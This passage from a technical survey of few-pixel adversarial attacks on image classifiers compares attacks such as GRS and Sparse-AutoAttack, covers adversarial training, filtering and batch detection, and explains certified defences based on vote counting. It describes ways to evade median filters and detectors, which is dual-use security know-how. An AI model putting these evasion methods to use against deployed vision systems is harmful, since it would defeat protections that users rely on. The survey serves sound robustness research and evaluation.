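5. Run the network on the new image and keep the swap only if the margin falls. Until the attack accepts a swap, don't propose the same pixel again.
6. Return to step 2 until the label is wrong or the iterations run out.

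As in Sparse-RS, the swaps are large at first, here 80% of the support, and shrink over the run.

The temperature, T, controls how closely the attack follows a ranking. The attack draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's prediction exceeds the average. GRS uses T = 4 when adding pixels to the support and T = 1 when removing them. A candidate for addition that is two standard deviations above the average is therefore 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average candidate. For removal, the ratio is 7.4.

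A high temperature for additions matters on ImageNet because a few pixels have extreme predictions. On the three robust convolutional networks tested there, a temperature of 2 would effectively limit the choice of new pixels to between one and three out of about 50,000. Lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one network and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another. The ban on repeated proposals addresses the same problem, and removing it raised robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the three networks.

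### Attack against attack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the attacks on 18 main settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Each attack had 10,000 iterations or queries, which PGD0 split into restarts of 100 steps. Each network was tested on 1,000 or 2,000 images, none of which had been used to tune GRS. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for six of the settings. The Sparse-PGD column shows whichever of its two versions was stronger.

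| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | PGD0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
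| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 48.2 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 55.1 |

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it in 17 of the 18 settings. The exception was the L2 network in the table. GRS had a statistically significant lead in eight settings, and the two attacks were level in nine.

GRS also needs less computation than sparse-AutoAttack. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, each iteration of GRS or Sparse-PGD is equivalent to three forward passes, and each Sparse-RS query is one. An iteration of sparse-AutoAttack, which combines three attacks, is then equivalent to up to seven. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running the three attacks in full took 527 to 699 seconds. The official Sparse-RS code took more than half of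 that time, so part of the difference is due to the software.

σ-zero and PGD0 fell well behind on CIFAR-10. On the nine public robust networks, they left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack did. The test puts σ-zero at a disadvantage, because it minimises the number of changed colour values and has no pixel budget to aim for. An error that needs 21 pixels counts as a failure when the budget is 20. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, σ-zero was much closer, and on two robust networks it was level with GRS.

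The preprint reports experiments that changed one rule of GRS at a time to see which matters most. Accepting every candidate had by far the largest effect, raising robust accuracy by 9 to 29 points. On the L-infinity network in the table, it rose from 4.6% to 26.1%. In an earlier version of the attack, using random corner values instead of the gradient's signs weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and drawing pixels with equal probability weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3.

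An attack can accept every step and still work well. Sparse-PGD does, and it left only 9.4% on the same network. Its scores accumulate information from many gradients, whereas GRS draws each proposal at random and relies on the acceptance test to discard the bad ones.

GRS has several limits, most of which the preprint states itself:

- The theory covers single steps and assumes that the margin has no sharp bends, which is only piecewise true of networks with rectified linear units. It helps to explain the measurements but can't predict them.
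- Sparse-AutoAttack was significantly stronger on the L2 network, and also on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 pixels. With 50 pixels on that ResNet-50, it was stronger than one of three GRS runs that differed only in their random draws.
- Three of the settings came from a comparison of nine variants on two ImageNet networks. On the test images, the gains were similar on most networks but not significant on the ordinary ResNet-50.
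- On one network trained against Sparse-PGD, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points even though none of the measurements there favoured the gradient. The preprint leaves this unexplained.

Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, but it also missed 263 that sparse-AutoAttack broke. On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, the two attacks together left 56.3% of images unbroken. The two squares left 46.7% on what appears to be the same network, so even the combined figure is probably about ten points too high.

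### What a result needs to state

A report of robust accuracy should state whether the budget counts pixels or colour values, because changing 24 pixels is very different from changing 24 colour values. It should also give the size of the budget, and preferably results for several sizes. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.6% with three pixels, 5.7% with five and 0.1% with ten, so a single large budget would make almost any ordinary network look equally vulnerable.

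Which of two models is more robust can depend on the pixel budget and the attack. Under sparse-AutoAttack with five pixels, the L2 network in the last table has a robust accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 44.3% for the L-infinity network. With 20 pixels, the L-infinity network leads by 1.6 points under sparse-AutoAttack, but the L2 network leads by 1.8 points under GRS. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, the two networks' robust accuracies are 3.8% and 3.9%, too close to rank them.

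The report should also include the number of iterations, any restarts, and any changes to an attack's default settings. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was very weak with fewer than 100 iterations and was still improving after 10,000. Attacks run for the same number of iterations can also differ in computation, since an iteration with a gradient takes about three times as much computation as a query.

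Readers also need to know how many images the test used, which ones, and whether they include images the model misclassified before the attack. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than many of the differences between strong attacks. Running both attacks on the same images makes a comparison more precise, because the difference then depends only on images where one attack succeeds and the other fails.

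At least one of the attacks should work without gradients. The network trained against Sparse-PGD had a robust accuracy of 80.3% against the two gradient attacks in sparse-AutoAttack, and adding Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, lowered this to 61.3%. GRS found even more errors on this network, but it needs gradients to propose changes, so it can't replace a black-box attack on a classifier such as ABS, whose gradients take too much computation.

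## Training and detection as defences

In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images instead of the originals. In each round, an attack alters a batch of training images, and the optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. For sparse changes, training solves

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of the largest loss of x + δ, subject to L0(δ) ≤ k and the box constraint.

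The attack used in training only approximates the largest loss. If it misses the worst changes to the image, the network never learns to resist them, so the defence depends on how well the attack finds them.

### The first L0-trained networks

Croce and Hein trained a network against their projected gradient attack, PGD0. On CIFAR-10, the attack ran for 10 iterations per batch and could change 20 pixels. They trained another network against the σ-map version, which only makes changes that are hard to see. The table gives accuracy in percent, and accuracy under attack was measured on 500 images. CornerSearch produced the scattered changes, and PGD0 with the σ-map produced the faint ones.

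| Training | No attack | 10 pixels, any strength | 100 pixels, faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.38 | 2.2 | 27.6 |
| PGD0 | 82.31 | 46.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD0 with σ-map | 76.24 | 5.6 | 62.8 |

Training with PGD0 raised robust accuracy from 2.2% to 46.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by six points. Neither kind of training gave much protection against the other kind of change. On MNIST, the drop in ordinary accuracy was larger in relative terms, because the error rate on unaltered digits rose from 0.83% to 3.62%.

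The network trained with PGD0 kept 54.8% robust accuracy under that attack, nearly nine points more than under CornerSearch. Zhong and Liu later found a much wider gap when they trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with PGD0 and tested it against 20-pixel attacks. Its robust accuracy was 56.0% under PGD0 but 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack, so the training had given it little protection against sparse-AutoAttack.

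Croce and Hein's 46.0% is therefore probably too high as well, but the size of the error is unclear because the networks differ. With 10 pixels, even CornerSearch left only 20.7% on Zhong and Liu's version of the network.

### Training with Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu replaced PGD0 with their own attack, Sparse-PGD, which they ran for 20 iterations per batch. Their first training method, sAT, uses only the attacked images. The second, sTRADES, uses the loss from an earlier method, TRADES, which has one term for errors on the original image and another for differences between the network's predictions on the original and attacked images.

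Training against L-infinity attacks is easier than training against sparse attacks because an L-infinity attack only has to choose pixel values, while a sparse attack must also find the right pixels within its 20 iterations. Sparse-RS, a random search attack, gave trivial results when used for training with the same 20 iterations.

Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD to the short runs in three ways. For each batch, they chose at random between its two versions, one that updates the colours of all pixels and one that updates only those in the support. They waited until the support had been unchanged for 10 iterations, instead of three, before redrawing the scores, to give the attack time to improve the colours. They also trained against attacks on 120 pixels to prepare the network for attacks on 20.

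The table shows how much each choice matters for sTRADES on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels.

| Training recipe | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 61.7% |
| Only the version that updates the support's colours | 41.5% |
| Only the version that updates all colours | 39.4% |
| Alternating versions every five passes through the data | 51.5% |
| Redrawing after three unchanged iterations | 51.7% |
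| Training with 20 pixels | 34.0% |
| Training with 80 pixels | 54.5% |
| Training with 200 pixels | 55.5% |

Networks trained against L-infinity attacks usually face the same limit in training and testing, such as 8/255. Sparse training benefits from a larger budget than the one used in testing, because the short attack used in training often picks the wrong pixels. Two random sets of 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image share 0.4 pixels on average, while a random set of 120 shares 2.3 with a set of 20. Sparse-PGD doesn't choose pixels at random, but the more it changes, the more of the dangerous ones it is likely to include. Zhong, Huang and Liu confirmed this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025), where the overlap between the training attack's pixels and those chosen by sparse-AutoAttack grew with the training budget.

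Zhong and Liu trained separate networks for each test budget. The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack, both in percent.

| Test budget | PGD0 training | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 85.8 / 15.1 | 86.4 / 57.4 | 89.8 / 71.6 |
| 15 pixels | 83.7 / 5.6 | 80.9 / 37.6 | 90.3 / 63.7 |
| 20 pixels | 77.5 / 2.4 | 84.5 / 36.2 | 89.8 / 61.7 |

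An ordinary ResNet-18 had 93.9% accuracy without an attack and at most 0.5% under any of these attacks. sTRADES gained more than 60 points of robust accuracy at each budget and lost about four points of accuracy without an attack. The results for sAT are less regular, and Zhong and Liu describe its training as relatively unstable.

### How much of the robustness survives

The evaluations attacked the trained networks directly, with full access to their gradients. But later attacks have lowered the robust accuracy figures. With 20 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports robust accuracy under GRS of 34.8% for sAT, compared with 35.2% under sparse-AutoAttack, and 58.0% for sTRADES, compared with 61.3%. Using both attacks together reduced sAT's robust accuracy to 31.9%.

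Attacks with grouped pixels lower the estimates much further. On CIFAR-10, two small squares had already reduced what appears to be the sTRADES network to 46.7%. The gap is far wider on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Zhong and Liu trained a ResNet-34 there with sAT and tested it on 500 images:

| Permitted change | Most pixels changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 200 | 61.2% |
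| One 14 by 14 patch | 196 | 14.6% |
| Two 10 by 10 patches | 200 | 10.0% |

All three rows appear to describe the same network, since accuracy without an attack is 86.2% in each test. Like the squares on CIFAR-10, the patches fit within the budget for scattered pixels, so the network's true robust accuracy against 200-pixel attacks is at most 10.0%. The scattered-pixel attack missed more than half of the images it could have broken.

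Zhong and Liu interpret the patch results as showing that training doesn't protect a network against unseen types of perturbation. But the training attack's constraints allowed these patches, and neither that attack nor the evaluation found them.

Training a classifier on patches makes it more robust to them, but the defender has to know which shapes to expect. A network trained against 10 by 10 patches had 35.8% robust accuracy when the attacker could place two of them. On CIFAR-10, training on 3 by 3 squares raised robust accuracy against two such squares from 46.7% to 72.3%.

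Some of the robustness is real. On CIFAR-10, the sTRADES network scores 46.7% under two squares, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary network. Zhong and Liu also found that successful scattered changes on the sAT ImageNet-100 network lie mostly on the foreground object, where a change is more likely to affect what the picture shows.

### Training with a single attack step

Each training batch needs 20 gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights. A one-step attack would cut the total from 21 to two. Zhong and colleagues tried one-step attacks in training on CIFAR-10, with up to 20 pixels changed at test time. Robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

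The cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One sAT network correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images, 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, and none under sparse-AutoAttack. It probably did better on the one-step attack's images than on unaltered ones because that attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient. The changed pixels can then reveal the label, and the network learns to use them.

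With L-infinity and L2 attacks, catastrophic overfitting arises because the one-step changes have the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also explains it for sparse attacks by applying the sparse changes at partial strength. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69.1% at 20% strength and rose to 80.4% at 40%. Some weaker changes caused errors, but far too few to explain a robust accuracy of zero.

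The problem was the one-step attack's choice of pixels. Zhong and colleagues compared the pixels it chose with those chosen by sparse-AutoAttack and found almost no overlap. A one-step attack starts with random colours and scores, computes one gradient and uses it to select which pixels to change. That gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a full pixel change, and the attack never computes a second one to check its selection, so it can't replace a bad pixel.

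Most existing remedies don't improve the positions of the perturbed pixels. Zhong and colleagues tuned eight methods designed for dense attacks, and seven reached only 0.0% to 14.1% robust accuracy. The eighth, NuAT, penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and attacked images, and reached 51.9%. With the training budget raised to 120 pixels, one-step sAT still had 0.0% robust accuracy, and its accuracy on unaltered images was only 32.5%.

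### Why the loss surface is rough

The failure of the larger budget suggests a second problem. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which works best when each step changes the loss and its gradient only slightly. But a tiny adjustment to the weights can completely change which pixels are most damaging to alter, so the network ends up training on a different altered image.

Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations of the same image before and after a change in the weights. Then

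change in the loss gradient ≤ A × change in the weights + B,

where B = L × distance(δ₁, δ₂) + 4M.

A, L and M are constants of the network. L limits how quickly the gradients of the network's scores with respect to its weights change with the image, and M limits how quickly the scores change with the weights. The first term of the bound shrinks to zero as the change in the weights does, but B doesn't, and it grows with the distance between the two perturbations.

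The largest possible Euclidean distance between two permitted perturbations varies greatly between budgets. The table gives this distance for a CIFAR-10 image under typical training budgets, calculated from the budgets and the box constraint.

| Budget | Largest distance |
|---|---|
| L2 of 0.5 | 1.0 |
| L-infinity of 8/255 | 3.5 |
| L1 of 24 | 6.9 |
| L0 of 120 pixels | 26.8 |

In the L0 case, the two perturbations each change 120 pixels, with none in common. They therefore differ in 720 colour values, and the Euclidean distance between them is √720, or 26.8. With 20 pixels each, the distance is 11.0, which is still larger than for the other norms. A larger training budget therefore helps the attack find the right pixels but makes the loss surface rougher.

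The bound only shows how rough the loss surface could be. Zhong and colleagues also plotted the loss around trained networks while shifting the weights slightly in two directions. The loss varied by tens of units with an L0 budget of one pixel, but by about one unit or less with the usual L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets.

### Soft labels and a trade-off loss

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss surface in two ways, one of which is to use soft labels. An ordinary label puts all its weight on one class, such as "cat", while a soft label moves some of it to the other classes, for instance by using the network's earlier predictions. Zhong and colleagues' limit on how fast the loss can change is proportional to the label weight on classes whose probability is rising. Probabilities add up to one, so they can't all rise together, and if every class has some weight, the limit never counts all of it.

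A trade-off loss combines the loss on the original image with the loss on the attacked image. When the worst set of pixels changes abruptly, only the second term is affected, so giving that term half the weight makes its jumps half as large. The benefit appears in the one-step results, where sTRADES, which uses such a loss, reached 31.0% and sAT reached 0.0%.

Zhong and colleagues call their best combination of these techniques Fast-LS-l0 and report that it also improves multi-step training. They report that smoothing eliminates catastrophic overfitting and significantly narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training. Smoothing doesn't correct a poor choice of pixels, though, so networks trained with it need the same grouped-pixel robustness tests as those trained with sAT and sTRADES.

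### Filtering out stray pixels

A defender can also try to remove the changed pixels before the image reaches the network. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, channel by channel. In a 3 by 3 window with eight black pixels and one white one, the median is black, so the filter erases the white pixel, whereas an averaging filter would leave a grey smudge.

The filter also removes real detail. A white line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so it disappears too. This loss matters most on small images such as those in CIFAR-10.

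Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, detects adversarial inputs by comparing the network's predictions on the original input and on simplified copies. The defender rejects the input if the predictions differ too much. One kind of copy has a median filter applied, and another has fewer colours. Reducing the number of colours is of little use against sparse attacks, because many of them set channels to 0 or 1, and rounding every channel to 0 or 1 leaves those values unchanged.

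An attacker who knows about the median filter can group the changed pixels so that most of them survive it. For example, a 3 by 3 filter removes only the four corner pixels of a white 4 by 5 rectangle on a black background, leaving 16 of its 20 pixels. The filter therefore restricts the attacker to a small patch instead of scattered pixels, but it doesn't stop the attack.

Filters can also make a network look more robust than it is. In a uniform black area, changing one pixel has no effect after filtering, but changing five in the same window can turn the centre white. An attack that tests pixels one at a time would find nothing, as in the four-pixel example where A and B only work together. A fair test must therefore include attacks that change several neighbouring pixels at once.

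He, Wei and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker who takes feature squeezing into account could still fool the combined squeezers with low distortion. They measured distortion in the L2 norm, so their result concerns dense changes rather than attacks with a limit on how many pixels change.

### Truncating a weighted sum

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani developed a defence that acts inside the classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. One extreme product can outweigh all the others, so their classifier removes the k largest and the k smallest products before adding the rest.

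Suppose the products are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, and a positive sum means "cat". The attacker may change one input and turns the product 0.6 into −5:

| | Ordinary sum | Sum without the largest and smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| After the attack | −3.5 | 1.0 |

The truncated sum leaves out −5 and 0.5, and the label stays "cat". No other change to a single product would bring the truncated sum below 1.0. The defence loses some evidence even without an attack, because it always discards the products that favour "cat" most strongly.

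Delgosha and colleagues analysed data in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. Their method first filters out inputs that are too easy to exploit, then truncates the sum of the rest. The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the classifier and chooses the worst permitted change for each input. They proved that, for independent inputs, the method's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of inputs grows.

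Beliaev and colleagues combined truncation with adversarial training and extended it to neural networks, with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR. The optimality proof doesn't cover those networks. Truncation also suits only layers that combine many inputs at once. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image adds only 27 products, so removing the 20 largest and 20 smallest would leave nothing.

The box constraint also reduces the benefit on images. A colour value between 0 and 1 can change its product by no more than the size of its weight, so reaching −5 requires a weight of at least that size. Because a discarded product has no gradient, a truncated network needs testing with attacks that don't rely on gradients. Random search needs no adaptation because it queries the truncated network directly.

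### Detecting attacks in a batch of images

Instead of correcting an attacked image, a defender can raise an alarm. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whole batches of incoming images rather than single ones. Their detector works as follows:

1. Run the batch and a reference set of clean images through the classifier, and record the features from its next-to-last layer.
2. Measure how widely the features spread in each set, and compute the difference.
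3. Add random noise to the images and compare how the features of the two sets respond. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary and should give less stable responses.
4. Combine both differences into one number.
5. Mix the two sets, divide them at random many times and compute the same number for each division. Raise an alarm if the real number exceeds, say, 95% of the random ones.

The last step limits false alarms to 5% when the batch comes from the same source as the reference images. A harmless change, such as a different camera, can also trigger the alarm, because the test only detects that the two sets differ.

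Earlier detectors of this kind mainly compared average features and needed large batches. One detected 91.43% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59.30% of batches of 20. USAD detected almost all batches of 10 images altered by up to 4/255 per colour value. It still outperformed the earlier detectors when only 20% of the images in a batch were adversarial. Zhou and colleagues report that USAD also remained robust against an adaptive attack designed to evade it.

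The 4/255 result comes from a dense attack, so it can't be assumed to hold for few-pixel changes without a separate test. A sparse attack may leave a different trace in the features, particularly if its designer adds the detector's score to the attack's loss.

Whether a batch test detects an attack also depends on how many altered images the attacker submits. Sparse-RS may submit hundreds of altered versions of one image, which could fill several batches. A white-box attacker with a copy of the network can prepare the change offline and submit a single image. That image would make up 1% of a batch of 100, far below the 20% in the reported tests.

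## Guarantees against a bounded number of changed pixels

An attack can miss an error that a different change to the pixels would have caused, as happened often on the ImageNet-100 network that Zhong and Liu trained. A certificate rules out such missed errors by proving that changing r or fewer pixels in a given image, at any positions and to any colours, cannot alter the classifier's prediction. The largest r for which the proof succeeds is the image's certified radius.

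Certified accuracy at r is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. The label has to be correct because a certificate only guarantees that the prediction stays the same, even if it is wrong. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under an attack. If an attack fails on 700 of 1,000 correctly classified images and a proof succeeds on 550, the true robust accuracy for these images is between 55% and 70%. It is unknown whether a harmful change exists for the remaining 150 images on which the attack failed.

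Most certificates for sparse changes apply only to classifiers designed to make the proof easy, usually ones that combine many votes. Exact verification also works on networks without this kind of design, but so far only on small ones.

### Voting on images with most pixels missing

The classifier in Levine and Feizi (2019), *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, makes many copies of an image, each of which keeps *e* randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the rest. A network labels each copy, and the classifier returns the most common label. If an attacker changes only a few pixels, most copies contain none of them, so the labels of those copies don't change.

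The guarantee comes from counting copies. An image with d pixels has C(d, e) possible copies, where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e items from d. If the attacker changes r pixels, C(d − r, e) of the copies avoid all of them. A random copy therefore contains at least one changed pixel with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e).

With five pixels, copies that keep two and one changed pixel, 6 of the 10 possible copies avoid the change, so Δ = 0.4.

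Only copies with a changed pixel can change their vote. In the worst case they all supported the winning label before the attack and all desert it afterwards, so its share of the votes, p, falls by Δ. If

p − Δ > 0.5,

the label still has a majority and the prediction can't change.

For an MNIST image with d = 784 and e = 45, the probability that a copy avoids eight changed pixels is

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 = 0.622.

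Δ is therefore 0.378, and the winning label needs more than 87.8% of the votes. The table gives the requirement for other numbers of changed pixels.

| Changed pixels | Largest shift in votes | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible |

Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee covers changes to no more than 11 pixels. The calculation is conservative, because a real network would still label many of the affected copies correctly.

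### How many pixels to keep

Keeping fewer pixels makes each copy less likely to contain a changed pixel, but also harder to classify. Levine and Feizi tested 20 values of e on MNIST, three of which appear below. The formula gives the radius for a unanimous vote.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Radius if the vote is unanimous | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.05% | 21 | 5 |
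| 45 | 96.72% | 11 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 5 | 4 |

With 25 pixels, the network makes too many mistakes for most images to come near the limit of 21 changed pixels. With 100 pixels, the votes are nearly unanimous, but the limit is only 5.

The network also has to distinguish a blank pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi add a second channel containing 1 − s for each grey value s, so black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a blank pixel is (0, 0). Colour images get six channels instead of three. Filling the blank pixels with the average colour of the training set worked almost as well, lowering the median radius from 8 to 7 on MNIST and leaving it at 7 on CIFAR-10.

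### Confidence and lost accuracy

An MNIST image has more than 10^73 possible copies with 45 pixels, so the classifier votes on a sample of them. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the leading label and another 10,000 to calculate a lower bound on its vote share. They set the confidence level at 95%, so the procedure has up to a 5% chance of issuing a false certificate for an image. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the median radii on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same. The classifier can also abstain when the vote is too close to identify a winner.

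The table shows the results for the best value of e on each dataset. The medians count every misclassified image as a failure.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with voting | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.72% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.02% | 78.25% | 7 |
| ImageNet, 400 images | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.15% | 61.00% | 16 |

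Accuracy falls by about 15 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Overfitting caused part of the loss on CIFAR-10. The network labelled 99.33% of the incomplete training images correctly but only 74.08% of the incomplete test images, although it had probably never seen the same selection of pixels twice.

On ImageNet, the median radius among the correctly classified images was 33 pixels. The formula allows a radius of at most 34, which requires a unanimous vote, so the votes must have been almost unanimous on about half of those images. For that half, the proof method limits the radius more than the network's mistakes do.

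At about the same time, Lee and colleagues developed a similar method that replaces the unselected pixels with random colours instead of blanks. Its median radius was 4 pixels on MNIST and one colour value on ImageNet, which covers a change to one channel of one pixel. Levine and Feizi's radius of 16 covers changes to all three channels of 16 pixels.

Random colours are worse than blanks because they hide which pixels are original. Levine and Feizi calculated the difference for ImageNet-sized images, keeping about a tenth of the colour values and assuming that all images are equally likely. A copy with blanks carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original image, while a copy with random colours carries about 51,000.

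To see how pessimistic their certificates were, Levine and Feizi ran the Pointwise attack on the MNIST classifier. This attack causes an error and then restores pixels one by one. On 275 images, it had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The classifier's true median radius is therefore probably between 8 and 31. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, as Sparse-RS did for the MNIST classifier ABS.

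### Comparing the winner with the runner-up

A label can win a vote among ten classes without a majority, so requiring more than half of the votes is often too strict. If the runner-up has a share of q, the winner stays ahead as long as

p − q > 2Δ,

because the attacker can take at most Δ from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Levine and Feizi stated this rule too but used the majority rule in their experiments. The comparison needs reliable bounds on the shares of several classes at once, which increases the sampling error.

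For example, suppose a classifier keeps 25 pixels of an MNIST image, and the winning class gets 66% of the votes and the runner-up 9%. The majority rule then certifies 5 pixels, while the runner-up rule certifies 10.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the runner-up rule is tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger radius from the same vote shares without assumptions about the network that labels the copies. They also round each share to a multiple of 1/C(d, e), since a whole number of copies must vote for each label, but with more than 10^73 copies the rounding has no practical effect.

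*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) reports tests in which the version by Jia and colleagues raised the median radius to 10 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it kept 25 pixels and was 93.1% accurate. Levine and Feizi's classifier had almost the same accuracy with 25 pixels, but its median radius was 5. The comparison with the runner-up probably explains most of the gain, though the newer version also used up to 100,000 copies per image.

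Jia and colleagues extended the guarantee to classifiers that return several labels. A label drops out of the top three only if three rivals overtake it, and the attacker has to divide the votes gained among them. Suppose a label has 40% of the votes and its closest rivals have 25%, 15% and 10%. With d = 784, e = 45 and three changed pixels, Δ is 0.163, so the label keeps at least 23.7%. The two weaker rivals start with 25% between them and can reach at most 41.3%, so at least one of them ends with no more than 20.7%. The label therefore remains in the top three, although its first place is guaranteed against only one changed pixel.

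Jia and colleagues proved that nobody can increase the radius for the top three labels by more than one pixel without further assumptions. On ImageNet, the correct label provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change any five pixels. The same group's earlier guarantee for Euclidean distance gave 9.0% when converted to a pixel count. Changing five colour pixels can move an image a Euclidean distance of up to √15, or about 3.9, so the converted guarantee also has to cover every dense change of that length.

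### One vote for each block of pixels

The tightness proof allows the network to behave in the worst possible way on every copy that contains a changed pixel. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid this by dividing the pixels into T separate blocks and training a small network on each, so changing one pixel can change only one vote.

A changed vote can reduce the gap between the winner and the runner-up by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up can gain it. The certified radius is therefore half the gap, rounded down (with a small correction for ties). Suppose 60 networks each classify an MNIST image from about 13 of its pixels. If 40 vote for "7" and 15 for "1", the gap is 25 and the radius is 12 pixels. If the vote were unanimous, the radius would be about 30.

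The blocks work best when each takes regularly spaced pixels from the whole image, such as every 60th pixel. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, and the most useful ones tend to lie near the centre, so regular spacing gives each network a similar amount of useful information. Regularly spaced blocks raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST compared with random blocks.

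Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a run-off election, in which every network chooses between the two leading labels. Suppose six networks vote for "cat", five for "dog" and three for "ship". The gap is one, so a single changed vote could make "dog" the winner. In a run-off, the three "ship" networks choose between "cat" and "dog". If they all prefer "cat", it wins nine to five, and changing one vote can't reverse the result. Pushing "cat" out of the top two would also take at least two changed votes. The certified radius is therefore 1 instead of 0.

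The table compares the methods. It lists two settings for block voting, one with the same median radius as the version by Jia and colleagues and one with the largest median radius.

| Method | MNIST: median radius | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: median radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copies, majority rule | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
| Random copies, Jia and colleagues | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
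| Blocks, equal radius | 10 | 96.1% | 10 | 75.0% |
| Blocks, largest radius | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

The blocks are clearly more accurate at the same radius. At the largest radii, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 62.4%, about 30 points below that of an ordinary network.

The certificates contain no sampling error because the classifier counts every vote. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.007 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the random copies. Training is about ten times slower on a single computer because the settings with the largest radii use 60 networks on MNIST and 115 on CIFAR-10.

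The guarantee also covers tampering with the training data. If an attacker alters the same pixel in every training image, only one network learns from the altered values, so the attack changes at most one vote. Using random copies does not protect against this, because the same network classifies all of them.

A certificate against a given number of changed pixels also covers patches of that many pixels, whatever their shape. Block voting with 180 networks had a certified accuracy of 41.6% on CIFAR-10 against any 24 changed pixels. BagCert, a defence designed for patches, reached between 43.1% and 60.2% against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on their shape. Block voting's certified accuracy is therefore 1.5 percentage points below BagCert's for the rectangle shape on which BagCert does worst, but its guarantee also covers several patches at once, as long as they total no more than 24 pixels.

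### Using where the images lie

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) replaces voting with a nearest-neighbour method called Box-NN. The classifier stores a set of labelled boxes and gives an image the label of the nearest one. Each box has a permitted range for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges. For example, an image with the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 has a distance of 1 from a box with the ranges 0.1 to 0.3, 0 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6.

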